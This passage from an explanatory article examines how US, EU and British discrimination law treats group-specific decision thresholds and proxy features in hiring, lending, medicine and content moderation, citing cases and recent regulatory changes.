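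Using race to estimate the risk of a disease but not the harm it causes can also mislead. Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than White women, so fewer of them qualify for preventive drugs under a model that includes race. Yet their death rate from the disease is 40% higher. If preventing a case did 40% more good for Black women, the risk threshold for offering them the drugs should fall from 1.67% to about 1.2%. The adjustment would be smaller if the extra deaths came from poor treatment, which hospitals could improve directly.

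### American law on tests and credit

The clearest legal ban on group thresholds is section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Its text in the U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for good reasons, so an employer who found that a test underestimated women's ability could replace the test but could not add points to women's scores.

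Courts have been more flexible about physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a male trainee who did 29 push-ups sued the FBI, which required 30 from men and 14 from women. A federal appeals court held that an employer may set different cutoffs for men and women on a physical test if both cutoffs demand the same level of fitness.

That reasoning does not cover every accurate generalisation. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average. It is largely unsettled how section 106 applies to hiring algorithms, including whether every score counts as a test.

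The 1991 Act also covers cutoffs that are the same for everyone. Section 105 deals with disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. It amended the same provision of earlier law as section 106, according to govinfo's outline of the Act. Judge Mansmann, writing for an appeals court in a 1999 case about a running test for transit police, held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for the job. This requirement can conflict with an employer's cost calculation. If a bad hire costs ten times as much as turning away a good applicant, the employer would hire only people with at least a 91% chance of succeeding, which may be stricter than the job requires. If it is, the employer must lower the cutoff for everyone or find another test, because section 106 rules out lowering it for one group.

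In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for recipients of federal money. Neither step repeals the 1991 Act, so workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact.

The change in credit law went further. Until 21 July 2026, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed challenges to neutral rules with a disparate impact, meaning rules that disadvantage one group more than others. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that a lender needed a business justification for such a rule, and could still lose if a less discriminatory alternative existed. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended these challenges with a rule published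 on 22 April 2026. A claim now requires proof that the lender intentionally treated people differently. The Act still forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, which rules out separate cutoffs by race. It lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, provided applicants aged 62 or over don't lose points for it.

Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its own enforcement. The new rule reverses a nearly 50-year-old position, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the rule also prohibits or restricts targeting special purpose credit programmes by race, sex or religion. These programmes had been the nearest lawful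 equivalent in lending to a group threshold.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may reject the bureau's reading of the Act. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act does cover disparate impact.

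### Equal protection

The equal protection clause of the US Constitution binds governments, including courts and police forces, but not private companies. A government that classifies people by race must show a compelling reason and do so no more than necessary. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this test to admissions policies meant to help minorities and struck them down. The Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal effects alone do not violate the clause. A single detention threshold can therefore be constitutional even if it produces more false positives among black defendants.

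The test for sex is less strict, but accurate statistics may still not be enough to justify treating men and women differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. Police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving and 0.18% of women the same age. The men's rate was about eleven times the women's, but the law also restricted the other 98% of men. In 2016, however, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a version of COMPAS that took account of sex, because this made the score more accurate. The defendant had not made an equal protection claim.

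### European and British law

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 separates direct from indirect discrimination. Treating someone less favourably because of their race is direct discrimination, which an employer or business can almost never justify. A neutral rule that puts one race at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A bank can therefore defend a single threshold by showing that it meets this test, but separate thresholds by race are very hard to defend.

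Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar structure and covers sex, religion and other traits, though it allows direct discrimination by age to be justified. Good intentions are no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), decided under an earlier law, a council let people swim free from state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not, and the House of Lords ruled this unlawful. The EU's highest court ruled similarly on risk estimates in *Test-Achats* (2011), which stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex even when the statistics supported it.

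Both systems are much more permissive about checking for bias. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act (2024) allows providers of high-risk systems to process data on race, religion, health and other sensitive traits when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to more systems. The article does not exempt the resulting decisions from equality law, and a provider that had to delete the data could hardly use it to apply separate thresholds afterwards.

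Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equality, but this permission does not cover decisions about a particular person. Organisations can also have a legal duty to check for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

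### Different harms or equal rates

Singh and colleagues chose a single cutoff for everyone because they believe group thresholds violate discrimination law. They are right about employment tests and about race in lending, but their view is too broad for medicine, where doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 120 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood in women and below 130 in men.

Where the legal test is whether someone was treated less favourably, the reason for a group threshold could matter. Suppose the doctor gives chemotherapy to women but not men at a 17% risk of cancer, because the cancer is more aggressive in women. Each patient gets the decision with the best expected result for them, so neither is clearly treated less favourably. If the doctor instead refuses chemotherapy to women at a 25% risk to bring their false negative rate closer to men's, those women lose a treatment that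 is expected to help them.

American constitutional law might also treat the two approaches differently. The Supreme Court has long condemned racial balancing, the pursuit of fixed racial proportions for their own sake, and moving a threshold until detention rates match looks much like it. Huq's proposal would instead require a higher risk before detaining black suspects for minor offences, to reflect the greater harm of detention to their communities. It would still have to meet the strict test for racial classifications, and the lack of figures on that harm would be a serious weakness. It would also detain some white suspects while releasing black suspects who pose the same risk.

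No leading case in the United States, the EU or Britain concerns thresholds that a decision maker openly set by using a different cost ratio for each group. The law is even less clear for content moderation. Section 106 does not apply to deleting posts, but state laws such as California's Unruh Act forbid businesses to discriminate intentionally.

### Missing, inferred and overlapping groups

Many organisations cannot apply group thresholds, or even check for bias, because they don't know who belongs to which group. Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook write that platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. For some groups, the team had no data to test for unfairness. American lenders must collect applicants' race for most mortgages but generally may not ask for it on other loans.

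A platform can infer a person's group, for example from their name and address, but Bakalar and colleagues expect this to produce vastly more errors than self-reporting. Random errors make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 25% of group A's posts at the cutoff are bullying and 40% of group B's are, which implies cost ratios of 3 and 1.5. If the groups have equal numbers of posts at the cutoff and the platform assigns a fifth of each group's posts to the wrong group, it will measure 28% and 37%, which implies ratios of 2.6 and 1.7.

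When a platform infers group membership from the content of posts, its errors can make groups look different when they aren't. Suppose each group has 100 posts at the cutoff, 25 of them bullying. In each group, 40 posts use slang that the model mistakes for abuse, and only four of those are bullying. If the platform wrongly treats slang as a sign of group B, it will measure a bullying rate of 10% for B and 35% for A, although the true rate is 25% for both.

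Even accurate records put people into categories that may not fit them. Bakalar and colleagues recommend that groups match how users describe themselves and that users be able to correct mistakes. People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose the threshold is 14% for women, 20% for men, 25% for patients over 60 and 20% for younger patients. Those figures don't determine the threshold for a 65-year-old woman. Someone has to estimate the cost ratio for older women, usually from far fewer cases.

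### Group thresholds through other features

Removing group membership from a model does not guarantee that everyone faces the same threshold. Suppose a bank wants to narrow the gap in approval rates between two groups but cannot see who belongs to which. It finds a district where 80% of group B's applicants live, but only 20% of group A's. It lends there to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and requires 80% elsewhere. If those proportions hold at every level of risk, then among applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, the bank will approve 80% of group B and 20% of group A, so on average it applies a lower threshold to group B.

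A learning algorithm can produce such a rule without anyone designing it, as Wilms and Heitz found with the model trained on census records to predict high incomes. Sensitive data was used only to measure fairness during training, never as an input to the model. When the model was trained only for accuracy, its threshold was around 50% for both groups. The thresholds diverged only when it was also trained to narrow the gap in selection rates.

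The method has the practical advantage that the system needs no sensitive data when it makes decisions. Some people also think it is fairer because it applies the same written rule to everyone, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same answer. But it is less precise, because members of group A who live in the district get the lower threshold and the fifth of group B who live outside it do not. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law, if it treats explicit group thresholds as discriminatory, should treat such a model the same way, and what would then remain of the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

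American courts have accepted at least one deliberate use of this approach. A selective public high school in Virginia replaced its entrance test with a system that reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school, partly to make its intake more diverse. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The school did not consider any pupil's race. A model trained to narrow racial gaps is a harder case, because its training uses racial data to choose the rule. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money that neutral criteria may be unlawful if they are chosen as substitutes for race.

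Banning features that correlate with race would not resolve the dispute, because nearly everything that predicts risk correlates with race to some degree. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research on rules that try to remove race's indirect influence as well as its direct use. Under one prominent version of these rules, the only algorithm allowed in many situations makes the same decision about everyone, whatever their risk.
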